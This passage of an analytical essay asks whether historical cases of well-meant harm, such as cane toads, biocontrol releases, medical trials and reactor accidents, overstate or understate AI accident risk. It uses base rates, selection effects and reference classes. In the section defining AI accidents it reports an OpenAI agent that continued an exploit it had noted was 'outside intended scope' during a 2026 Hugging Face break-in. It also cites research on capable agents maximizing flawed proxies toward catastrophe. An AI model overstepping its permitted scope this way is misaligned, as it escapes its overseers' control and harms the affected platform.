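# Whether historical precedents of unintended harm overstate or understate AI accident risk

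## What counts as unintended harm, and what is an AI accident?

People who worry about accidents with artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from history that capable machines may do serious damage while trying to help, as well-meaning people have. A common example is the release of cane toads in Australia. In the 1930s, beetle larvae were eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane. Arthur Bell, of the state's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, heard at a conference in Puerto Rico that a large American toad had apparently cut beetle numbers there, and in June 1935 his colleague Reginald Mungomery caught 102 of the toads in Hawaii. All but one survived the journey, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, and on 19 August, after a few weeks of breeding, the Bureau released 2,400. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* says that nobody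 had studied what the toads might do to the environment or established that they would eat the cane beetles. The toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles, but their poison kills native predators, and they are still spreading west at an estimated 40 to 60 km a year.

Arguments from cane toads to AI usually rely on a generalisation. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues that new technologies often have unintended consequences that are hard to reverse, so AI probably will too. It proposes small experiments that find harms early, rather than a pause in development. *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026), a post on a personal blog, instead uses the analogy to warn that over-tight restrictions on the leading AI models will drive people to less restricted ones, which will then spread like the toads. Because the analogy can support warnings about both AI and AI safety measures,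 it is weak evidence until someone says which features of the toad case apply to AI.

### Unintended and unanticipated harm

Unintended harm is harm that the actor did not aim at, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Unanticipated harm is the narrower class of harm that the actor did not foresee. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton began the modern study of the subject in 1936 with *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, in which he asked why deliberate acts have results that the actor did not expect. He listed ignorance and error, including the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. Another cause was the "imperious immediacy of interest", where someone wants the direct result so badly that they ignore other consequences. Basic values can have a similar effect when they demand an act regardless of its consequences. His last cause was the prediction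 that changes people's behaviour and so makes itself false.

Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers came to use "unintended" instead and treated the two words as synonyms. The political scientist Frank de Zwart objected to this in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015), arguing that it obscures a large class of harms that people foresaw and did not want, but accepted for the sake of another goal. Many iatrogenic harms, meaning harms caused by medical care itself, are of this kind. For example, a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy knows that it will injure healthy tissue but does not intend the injury.

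The toads belong partly in each class. Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, wrote that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". He persuaded the federal Health Department to ban further releases, but Prime Minister Joseph Lyons lifted the ban in 1936 under pressure from the Queensland government and the press. According to a history of the decision in The Conversation, Froggatt's peers dismissed his fears as "radical and biologically impossible apprehensions". The people in charge had therefore heard the general warning and rejected it. But according to the same history, they did not understand at all how poisonous the toads would be to native animals that tried to eat them, which became the main problem.

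This distinction matters for AI because better prediction can only prevent harm that the actor failed to predict. Where somebody foresaw the harm and decision-makers disregarded it, the remedy is to weigh harms differently, or at least to listen to people like Froggatt. A list of historical blunders that mixes the two kinds overstates how useful superhuman foresight would have been.

### What an AI accident is

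An AI accident is harm from an AI system that pursues an acceptable aim but errs in judgement, knowledge or execution. The nearest category in the technical literature comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long statement of how Google DeepMind means to handle AI that matches highly skilled people across most non-physical work. They call it "mistakes": the system produces a short run of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. (Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the paper on its website, calls the same category "accidents".)

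The definition leaves out misuse, where the harmful aim comes from a person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can do harm this way while following its instructions perfectly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 recorded AI incidents, has a workable rule for sorting real cases by the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked. Under this rule, fraud committed with a flawless system is misuse, while harm from a system's errors when people use it for its evident purpose is not. This second group is still wider than accidents, because it also includes harm from bias and from design.

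The other exclusion is the system with a wrong aim, and this boundary is harder to draw. Two power-grid examples show the difference between a mistake and a wrong aim. In Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake, an AI agent running a grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a superintelligent coding agent that maintains a grid's software and maximises a score based on the number of outages and the results of periodic tests. The score only approximates what the utility company wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed approximation like this will tend to cause catastrophe. An agent acting at random in the same job would be nearly harmless, because it would struggle to get a single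 code change accepted.

More competence therefore pushes the two risks in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues list improved capabilities first among their remedies for mistakes. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate "harms from incompetence" from "harms from misdirected competence" and show that one intervention can reduce the former and worsen the latter. In their example, work to stop language models from making things up reduces misinformation but also makes a system with bad aims more effective. The hope that superior foresight will prevent harm applies only to accidents.

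Other writers define these terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, a definition broad enough to include some ordinary errors. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat accidents as something that makes every other risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category. They note that accidents happen "even with good intentions".

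The definition is harder to apply when training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that its developers are mistaken and that some harmful action is actually good. Shah and colleagues, who raise this case in a footnote, count it as misalignment because the model knowingly goes against what the developer wants. Yet the case also looks like an error of judgement, since the model believes it is doing good. A workable test is to ask what the system would do if someone gave it the missing fact. The grid agent would reduce the load if told about the worn line, so its outage is an accident. The model that believes its developers are mistaken already knows what they want and what the action will do, but goes ahead anyway, so the harm it causes is not an accident. By the same test, the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face was not an accident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor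 Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that one of the OpenAI agents involved had noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and carried on.

Großmann also gives a reason to settle the aim before looking at the result. An outcome alone cannot show that a system had the wrong aim, because a system with a good aim may do harm by accident, and almost any bad result can be relabelled "unintended" afterwards. He borrows the standard of negligence law, which judges an act by what the actor could have known at the time. If an AI system had invented the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000, and Transformers later severely damaged society, it would be odd to conclude that the system had been misaligned all along.

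### New situations and unlisted failures

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those in which it acts. The cane toads are an example. The evidence for them came from Puerto Rico, but the plan in Queensland required toads, which stay on the ground, to eat adult beetles that fly. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026) describes the equivalent in AI. Methods that assume a stable world with known boundaries do well at jobs like turning a wind farm's turbines to maximise output, where the goal is clear and success is easy to measure. Using AI to monitor wildlife for conservation is harder, partly because the monitoring itself helps cause a shift by changing how people use the land and how officials enforce the rules.

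An unknown unknown is a way of failing that nobody has listed, so nobody has given it a probability. The idea overlaps with novelty but differs from it, because a careful actor can know that a situation is new and slow down. Nothing prompts that caution with an unknown unknown, and a risk estimate that adds up the listed failures counts the unlisted one as zero. The toads' poison seems to have been an unknown unknown to the people who released them.

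### The two claims

On one view, the precedents overstate the danger from AI. The Bureau could have avoided its failure by checking whether the toads ate the beetles, and Queensland's own scientists had made useful observations that the planners ignored. An AI system that had read every relevant record, could simulate the release many times and checked before each action how the plan might fail would have caught the problem with little effort. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that, where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They would add staged deployment, automatic checks on the system's actions and a refusal to use AI where the stakes are extreme. They rate severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm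 from misuse or misalignment, and set it aside. But they define "severe" as enough to significantly harm humanity, and concede that their confidence partly reflects that high bar. The harm from the toads would not meet it, so their argument is compatible with many ordinary accidents.

The opposing view holds that the precedents understate the danger. People made their historical mistakes slowly, mostly one at a time, and in conditions that others had some experience of. Even so, the feedback was poor. Australia first declared the toad a problem species in 1950, and the first survey of its effects on native animals appeared in 1975, forty years after the release. An AI system may act in unprecedented circumstances, where its simulations share its blind spots, and it may take thousands of further steps before anyone notices the first bad result. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide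 AI risks, describes how a technology's effects can exceed its makers' expectations when others copy it many times or when the makers misunderstand how it will affect the world. Shah and colleagues remark that merely automating present human abilities, and running them at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. They are discussing capability, but the point also applies to errors.

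### Expected harm

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Some notation helps:

H = N × p × s

Here H is the expected harm over some period, N is the number of consequential actions, p is the chance that any one action causes unanticipated harm, and s is the average size of the harm when it occurs. A precedent overstates AI accident risk if people who rely on it estimate H too high, and understates it if they estimate H too low.

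Suppose people make 10,000 consequential decisions a year in some field, one in a thousand does unanticipated harm, and the average harm costs $1 million. An AI system with a tenth of the human error rate then takes over and makes a hundred times as many decisions.

| | N | p | Harmful actions | s | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
| AI, same number of actions | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
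| AI, a hundred times as many | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |

The system in the last row is ten times safer per action than the people it replaced, but it causes ten times as much harm in total. The claims that AI errs less and that AI accidents will do more damage can therefore both be true. To bring H back to the human level, the error rate would have to fall to a hundredth of the human rate, or the average harm to a tenth of what it was. The same arithmetic underlies Großmann's remark that rare failures accumulate at large scale. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million independent actions have about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

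The factors also affect one another. A system that makes fewer errors will tend to be given more work, and more important work, so a fall in p can raise N and s. Systems that share data or design may make errors on the same cases. These correlated errors don't change H if the averages stay the same, but they cluster the harms. If ten failures at once are worse than ten spread over a year, the clustering raises s. H measures only harm, so it leaves out what the extra actions achieve and the harm that would have followed from doing nothing.

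A precedent can mislead about each factor separately. The toads are little help in estimating p, because one remembered disaster doesn't show how many species introductions there were in all. A moth released in 1926 controlled Australia's prickly pear very successfully, but people cite it far less often. The toads are also a poor guide to N. People carried them to many of the roughly 138 territories they have colonised, but this took generations and a lot of shipping, whereas copies of one AI model could make the same bad choice everywhere in an afternoon. The toads' s was large because they breed, and most AI errors do not. The exceptions are things like the Morris worm, which *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) gives as a case of unintended harm. A graduate student released this computer worm meaning it to be harmless, and it proved far more virulent than he expected.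 For a more ordinary AI error, someone reasoning from the toads might put s ten times too high and N a hundred times too low. Even with p about right, their estimate of H would be a tenth of the true figure.

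## How often do well-meant interventions do serious harm?

People remember the introduction of the cane toad because it went wrong. A list of similar cases includes only interventions that did harm, and it would look the same whether one intervention in three had failed or one in three thousand. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded. Finding the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs among all cases of a kind, requires also counting the interventions that worked and those that had little effect.

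An invented example shows how much uneven reporting can inflate the apparent rate of harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 well-meant interventions do serious harm, a true rate of 5%. Harm attracts inquiries and newspaper stories, so suppose later writers know about 80% of the harmful cases (40) but only 2% of the 950 harmless ones (19). Harmful cases then make up 40 of the 59 known cases, or 68%, even if every report is accurate.

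The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

remembered odds of harm = true odds of harm × (share of harmful cases remembered ÷ share of harmless cases remembered)

Here the true odds are 50 to 950 and the ratio in brackets is 80 ÷ 2, or 40, so the remembered odds are 40 to 19. Someone who knew the ratio could divide by it and recover the 5%, but usually nobody does. If people were 400 times as likely to remember a harmful case as a harmless one, the same 68% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.5%. A list made up only of disasters is the extreme case, because it includes none of the harmless cases and the ratio is therefore undefined. AI incident databases have the same limitation, since they collect failures and leave out the uses that went well.

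### Pest control

Biological pest control is a good field for estimating how often well-meant interventions do serious harm, because its practitioners catalogue what they release, where and when. In the classical form, they bring in a pest's natural enemy, called an agent, from the pest's home range and hope that it settles permanently.

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, counted 512 agents, nearly all insects, released against weeds up to May 2012. They searched the literature for reports of damage to other plants and graded each case on a five-step scale from minimal to massive. They called damage significant from the third step up, where it goes beyond chewed leaves and affects a whole plant population. Only 43 agents had any recorded effect on other plants, and four, or 0.8% of the 512, did significant damage. Three of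 those four were beetles that attack thistles.

The fourth was the moth that had cleared Australia's prickly pear in one of the field's most famous successes. In 1957 people also released it in the Caribbean to control native cacti, and from there it reached Florida, either by itself or with nursery plants. It now threatens a critically endangered cactus in Florida, the only case of harm to a non-target plant that Suckling and Sforza rated as massive.

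In *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) counted every attack in the field on a native or useful plant, however slight. Of 457 agents released by 2008, 60 had made such an attack. Much of this was brief feeding near the weed, which stopped when the weed declined. Lasting attacks, in which the agent can live on the other plant without the weed, were much rarer. Hinz and colleagues thought only two agents, both thistle weevils, could reduce whole populations of other plants where people had deliberately released the weevils.

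Insects released to control insect pests show a similar pattern. *Exotic biological control agents* (Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, 2016) reports that people have introduced more than 2,000 such agents worldwide, and that an earlier global review found measured harm to native biodiversity from eight. Surveys that looked for any attack on other species found attacks by 16% of 313 parasitic insects introduced into North America and 22% of 243 agents introduced into Hawaii.

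| What the reviewers counted | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weed-control agents that attacked any other valued plant (Hinz and colleagues) | 60 of 457 | 13.1% |
| Weed-control releases that led to any such attack (Hinz and colleagues) | 122 of 1,517 | 8.0% |
| Cases of lasting attack, as a share of weed-control releases (Hinz and colleagues) | 43 to 1,517 | 2.8% |
| Weed-control agents that harmed whole plant populations (Suckling and Sforza) | 4 of 512 | 0.8% |
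| Insect-control agents with measured harm to native biodiversity (Hajek and colleagues) | 8 of more than 2,000 | under 0.4% |

The share falls more than thirtyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, mostly because the definition of harm gets stricter. Saying that pest control "often" or "rarely" backfires therefore means little without stating how much harm counts as a backfire.

None of these counts includes the cane toad, which is neither a weed-control agent nor an insect. Hajek and colleagues say that the toad and the rosy wolfsnail, another predator with a broad diet, had "catastrophic direct effects on biodiversity". Adding both to the last row would hardly change the percentage. But the fairer comparison would be with other broad-diet predators released without testing, which none of the reviews counts separately. Their rate of serious harm may well be much higher than 1%.

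The rate of serious harm also depends on whether we count all releases or only the agents that become established. Many agents die out soon after release and so do neither harm nor good. Messing and Wright, two researchers in Hawaii, estimate that about one in three attempts establishes a new natural enemy. Suckling and Sforza cite 61% for weed control. If these fractions hold for the agents in the table, the rate of serious harm per established agent is about 1.3% for weed control and 1.2% for insect control. Both are higher than the rates per release, but still much lower than a list of disasters would suggest.

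These rates also reflect how carefully people checked for harm before they acted. Until 1960, people tested weed-control agents mainly for safety to crops, or not at all, and 12% of the agents they released went on to attack other plants persistently. From 1991 to 2008, when tests routinely covered native plants, 1% did. Hinz and colleagues point out that tighter regulation may explain part of the fall. Recent releases have also had less time to show their effects.

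Hinz and colleagues also asked how many of the attacks were foreseeable. They split the record into 132 distinct cases and judged that 70 could have been predicted from information available before release, although 21 of these turned out worse than expected. The other 62 were surprises. In 58 of them nobody had tested the plant that was attacked, and in four a test had wrongly cleared it. More than half of the cases were therefore anticipated, or could have been, at least in part. One of the thistle weevils is a typical example. Researchers in the 1960s established that it would not eat crops but tested it on only one native thistle, because few people then valued native thistles.

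Such cases have shaped the field's reputation. Haley Catton, who studies crop insects for the Canadian government, told Worldcrunch that the public sees biological control as somewhat reckless, probably because of a few problem organisms from decades ago. Suckling and Sforza describe the worst cases as atypical but very frequently cited. All three work in or near the field and have some interest in its reputation, but the counts support their view.

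### New treatments in medicine

Doctors widely prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeat to prevent deaths from heart attacks, until a placebo-controlled trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Experts also once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs so that they would not choke on vomit, but large studies later found that this raised the risk of sudden infant death. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues describe both cases in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* and note that critics question how typical such well-known examples are.

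Randomised trials help to answer the critics, because researchers choose which treatments to test before they know the results. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) reviewed trials of new treatments for cancer, neurological disorders and other diseases in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*. The review covered 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients, according to PharmaTimes' *Limited comparative efficacy is good for trial ethics, find Cochrane researchers*. On average, very slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and the rest did the same or worse.

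"Worse" here means worse than a treatment that doctors already use, so the result doesn't mean that nearly half of new treatments are harmful. A cancer drug can be worse than the existing one and still be much better than nothing. The way researchers choose trials also pushes the result towards one half. Ethical rules allow them to assign patients at random only when they are uncertain which treatment is better, so they don't run trials of obvious improvements or of ideas that look dangerous. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that their sample is less than 1% of all randomised trials and leaves out commercially funded ones. The result does show that new treatments experts thought promising enough to test were improvements only slightly more often than not.

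Howick and colleagues come closer to a rate of harm. They took a random sample of reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, and found 1,567 interventions that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. The reviews quantified harms for only 577 of these. Of those, 127 showed statistically significant evidence of harm, which is 22% of the interventions with measured harms and 8.1% of all 1,567.

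The rate is 8.1% if the 990 interventions whose harms nobody quantified did no harm, and 22% if they did harm as often as the rest. The true rate is probably between the two, because researchers mostly measured harms for drugs, where they expect side effects.

Neither figure measures how often interventions do serious harm. Statistical significance does not depend on severity alone, so an unpleasant side effect of a life-saving drug counts the same as extra deaths. The reviewers rated the evidence as high quality for only 18 of the 127 findings. Chance will also have produced some of the findings. If all 577 interventions had been harmless and researchers had tested each of them once at the usual threshold, about 14 would still have shown statistically significant harm.

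### Harms that nobody traced

No single parent or doctor could have seen that the advice about sleeping babies was doing harm, because sudden infant deaths are rare, are scattered across many households, and also happen to babies who sleep on their backs. A list of disasters overstates the rate of harm because it leaves out the interventions that did no serious harm, but even a systematic count of all interventions can understate the rate if many harms go unnoticed.

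A typical trial can easily miss a rare fatal harm. The 743 trials in the Djulbegovic review had about 400 patients each on average, with roughly 200 on the new treatment. If that treatment kills one patient in a thousand, there is about an 82% chance that none of the 200 dies of it. If doctors then gave it to a million people, it would kill about a thousand. This is one reason some safety problems are discovered only after a drug is on the market.

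Critics of releasing species to control pests say that there is little evidence of harm because few people have looked for it, while some supporters take the shortage of evidence as a sign that the effects don't matter. Hajek and colleagues think that closer study would probably find more harm from the released species, at least locally, but also more harm from the pests they feed on. Often nobody counted the native species before a release, so there is no baseline, and a new species can stay scarce for years before it spreads. Indirect effects are even harder to trace. For example, flies released against knapweed, an invasive plant, seem to have increased the number of native deer mice.

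Suckling and Sforza admit that most programmes never checked the effects of their releases, but they argue that somebody would probably have noticed a whole plant population in decline. A case from Fiji gives some reason to doubt this. Biologists suspected that a fly released there against a coconut moth had also wiped out a native moth. Decades later, according to the most recent assessment that Hajek and colleagues cite, nobody can conclude that the fly did so without a comprehensive survey. If an extinction can remain in doubt for that long, smaller declines can surely go unnoticed.

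However, researchers would have to have missed a great many cases for serious harm to be as common as a list of disasters suggests. If they have found only one in five of the weed-control agents that seriously harmed other plants, the true number is 20 of 512, or 3.9%. To reach the 68% in the invented example, they would have to have overlooked about 344 agents that damaged whole plant populations, which is very hard to believe.

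For local, visible harms, the selection of disasters probably outweighs any undercounting, so people who reason from famous cases will overstate how often such harm occurs. I expect them to understate harms that are small in each instance and spread over many people, because anecdotes and ordinary trials both miss these. Needless precautions are even harder to detect, because when no accident happens, people can't easily tell whether the precaution prevented one.

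### Harms that would leave nobody to record them

A catastrophe that killed everyone could never appear in a historical record, because nobody would be left to keep one. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this biases estimates of extinction risk, because people who see only the histories with survivors will think catastrophes are rarer than they are. The term "anthropic shadow" refers to the possible histories that nobody could observe.

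Ćirković set out a simple version of the argument in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). His main example is the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago. A much weaker impact might not have cleared the way for humans, and a much stronger one might have left nothing to evolve into them. Our existence therefore limits what we could find in the geological record.

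Suppose a catastrophe strikes 200 of 1,000 planets and leaves no observers on 180 of them. Observers remain on 820 planets, the 800 that escaped and 20 that were struck. If the observers on each planet check its history, only 20 of the 820 groups, or 2.4%, will find a catastrophe, although the true rate was 20%.

In general, let P be the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance that it leaves no observers. Among surviving observers, the share who find a catastrophe in their past is

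P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ)

and the true rate exceeds this by a factor of

(1 − PQ) ÷ (1 − Q)

which is 8.2 in the example. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* calls the size of this error the "anthropic overconfidence parameter". When Q is zero the factor is 1, so the effect vanishes for harms that people always survive, such as the spread of the toads. As Q approaches 1 the factor grows without limit.

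Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had applied similar reasoning to particle physics in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* Some people feared that collisions at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. One reassurance was that similar collisions had occurred naturally for billions of years without destroying it. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, and they proposed a way to set an upper limit on the rate of such catastrophes that avoids this problem. That limit applies only to events unconnected with human activity, so it is no evidence that a technology with no natural counterpart is safe.

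Critics dispute that the anthropic shadow biases estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record. A 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, rejected the idea, and *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the shadow does not produce the kind of bias its proponents describe.

I think the crux is whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe per century is either 20% or 2%, that any catastrophe has a 90% chance of leaving no observers, and that ten centuries have passed without one. The probability of ten such centuries is 11% if the risk is high and 82% if it is low, so the record favours the low risk by about 7.6 to 1. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow says that we could only have observed a history with survivors, and so divides each figure by the chance that observers survive ten centuries at that level of risk. The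 figures become 78% and 98%, so the record favours the low risk by only 1.25 to 1 and provides little reassurance.

The critics seem to me to have the better case. If a prisoner survives a firing squad ten times without knowing whether the guns are loaded, he should conclude that they were probably empty, because his survival is much more likely if they were. This holds even though he could never have observed his own death. Our survival is likewise evidence of lower risk, and dividing it out discards that evidence.

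Even if the critics are right, a record with no catastrophes is weak evidence about very rare ones. If something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its chance per trial is below about 3 ÷ n. For the 1,517 weed-control releases, that limit is 0.2%. We have good biological reasons to think the chance that a released beetle would end civilisation is far lower, but we can't establish that from the number of releases. For a kind of action taken only 50 times, the limit is 6%.

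A catastrophe with a chance far below these limits can still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose each action of some kind has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage and a one-in-ten-million chance of doing $1 trillion. Ordinary accidents add $10,000 to the expected harm of each action, and the catastrophe adds $100,000. Yet after a thousand actions, the chance that the catastrophe has happened even once is only about one in ten thousand. An analyst who averaged past losses would therefore almost certainly estimate expected harm at around a tenth of its true value. For very large harms, the cases missing from the historical record are likely to matter more than the memorable ones in it, so the record will tend to understate the danger.

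## Which past cases should an estimate for AI start from?

Even careful counts find very different rates of harm in different fields. Under 1% of weed-control agents seriously damaged other plants, while about 8% of medical interventions showed evidence of harm. Applying either rate to an AI system requires deciding whether the system is more like a beetle released to control weeds or a new medical treatment. The past cases used to calculate the rate are called the reference class, and the choice of class can change an estimate more than any later step in the calculation.

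### One event, many classes

Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, use the sentencing of Charles Shonubi to illustrate the problem. Officers at John F. Kennedy airport caught Shonubi, a toll booth operator from New Jersey, with 103 heroin-filled balloons in his digestive tract. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled over what may have been eight trips. A government statistician estimated that total from the loads of other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. The statistician could equally have used smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers who lived in New Jersey, or toll booth operators, whose average load is presumably zero.

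In symbols, an event e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which lies inside the other, and the outcome P has a different frequency in each:

Pr(P | S₁) ≠ Pr(P | S₂)

When an event belongs to two classes with different frequencies, the data don't show which frequency to assign to it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This helps when one class contains the other, but narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the event itself.

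Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the reference class problem affect all the main accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief as well as those that define it as a frequency. To address this, he proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, "the chance that this system does harm" is incomplete, but it can have a definite value once a condition is added, such as "given that it is a new medical treatment".

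An AI system might set drug doses for hospital patients without waiting for a doctor's approval. It would be a new treatment, an automatic controller and a substitute for a professional, and each description points to a different set of past cases.

### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years. He called forecasts like the team's, which are built from the details of the project, the inside view. The outside view ignores those details and starts from the statistics of similar cases.

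Philip Tetlock, who has studied political forecasting for decades, recommends starting from past cases even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, but he pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. His advice makes a forecast possible but doesn't remove the reference class problem, since those three classes may well have different rates.

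Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that the phrase had come to cover almost anything. He had once urged people to use the outside view more, but he noticed that they also applied the name to extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, adjusting an estimate by feel for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI progress appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. His main worry was that reference classes have a good record in forecasting, and the shared name leads people to trust other methods that lack such a record.

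A reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful word. Another reader defended a broad distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his proposal, but he and the reviewer agree that people should say which method they are using. Kokotajlo reserves "analogy" for comparisons with few cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the cane toad is an analogy for AI, while "broad-diet predators released without testing" would be a reference class if somebody counted the cases.

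### How older hazards resemble AI

Four features of AI systems matter most for the comparison. People often can't see why a system acted as it did, it can act faster than they can intervene, some of its actions can't be undone, and many identical copies of it may run at once.

| Candidate class | Like AI | Unlike AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical interventions | Doctors may not know why a treatment works, and millions of people can receive the same one | Trials come first, harm usually develops slowly, and a drug does not choose its next action |
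| Species releases | The agents act on their own where nobody is watching | Spread takes years, and nobody can recall or update the animals |
| Aviation | Software controls many aircraft of the same design | The task is narrow, engineers understand the physics, and investigators study each serious accident |
| Nuclear power | Parts interact in ways that operators can misread, and severe accidents are rare | Plants are few and fixed in place, and many parts have known failure rates |
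| Automated trading | Identical programs act within a fraction of a second | Losses are mostly money, and exchanges can halt trading or cancel some trades |
| Delegated professionals | They use judgement on open-ended tasks and can't fully explain it | They work slowly, differ from one another and can lose their licences |

Automated trading is the best match for AI's speed. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. But a trading program handles a narrow stream of prices and orders, so its record is little help in judging the risk that an AI will misread an unusual request or misjudge a patient. Human professionals are a much better comparison for those tasks, although their errors are more scattered. One doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, while a flaw in an AI dosing system would affect every hospital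 that used it.

Whether harm can be reversed depends more on what the AI system is used for than on which class of past cases it is compared to. An operator can switch off a dosing system in seconds, which nobody could do with the toads, but doing so doesn't remove the drug already in a patient's blood.

A low accident rate can also result from good safety practice rather than from the technology itself. Flying, for example, is safe because of backup systems, trained crews and decades of investigated crashes. An AI system would not match aviation's accident rate just by being automatic. It would need equivalent protections, and the people who installed them would need time to learn from failures.

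### One task, very different estimates

Suppose the dosing system treats 10,000 hospital patients a year. The Harvard Medical Practice Study provides a suitable rate for delegated professionals. Its reviewers examined about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 and judged that medical care had injured 3.7% of patients badly enough to lengthen their stay or leave them with a disability at discharge. They blamed negligence for a little over a quarter of those cases, or injuries to about 1% of all patients.

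In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) gives a deliberately crude estimate for aviation of roughly one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights. He bases it on about 100,000 flights a day and an assumed rate of about three serious accidents a year.

| Reference class | Source | Rate of harm | Injured among 10,000 patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, all injuries from care | Harvard Medical Practice Study | 3.7% | 370 |
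| Hospital patients, injuries from negligence | Harvard Medical Practice Study | about 1% | 100 |
| Commercial flights | Price | 1 in 10 million | 0.001, or one every thousand years |

The highest estimate is 370,000 times the lowest. Even within the hospital records, the estimate changes almost fourfold depending on whether the system is held responsible for every injury or only those caused by negligence.

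Tested medical interventions and pest-control agents can't go in this table because their rates are in different units, per treatment or per species. These rates give the chance that the dosing system as a whole will turn out to do harm. They range from under 0.4% for insect-control agents to 22% for medical interventions with measured harms, a more than fiftyfold difference. Multiplying such a rate by 10,000 patients would be a mistake, and people make a similar mistake when they compare "one in ten new treatments" with "one in a million flights".

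For this task, the hospital rate is the best starting point. The system would hurt people in the same ways as a careless doctor, for example by missing a failing kidney or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the same nurses would be there to notice. The rate still needs adjusting, because the reviewers counted injuries from surgery and missed diagnoses as well as from drugs, and could find only what was in the records.

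### Nuclear power and modelled rates

When no class of past cases fits well, engineers can break a failure into smaller events whose rates they know. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large attempt to do this for a complex engineered system was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts drew fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. They also drew event trees, which start from one fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails.

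If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 50, the core overheats once in 50,000 years. But that figure assumes that the emergency cooling is no more likely to fail when the pipe breaks than at other times. If most breaks come from earthquakes that also disable the emergency cooling, the true figure is close to once in 1,000 years.

The study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of core melts at that rate was about 0.7. Five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

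People disagree about whether this refutes the estimate, because they count differently. The last column below gives the chance of seeing at least as many accidents as occurred if the true rate were one in 20,000 and accidents were independent.

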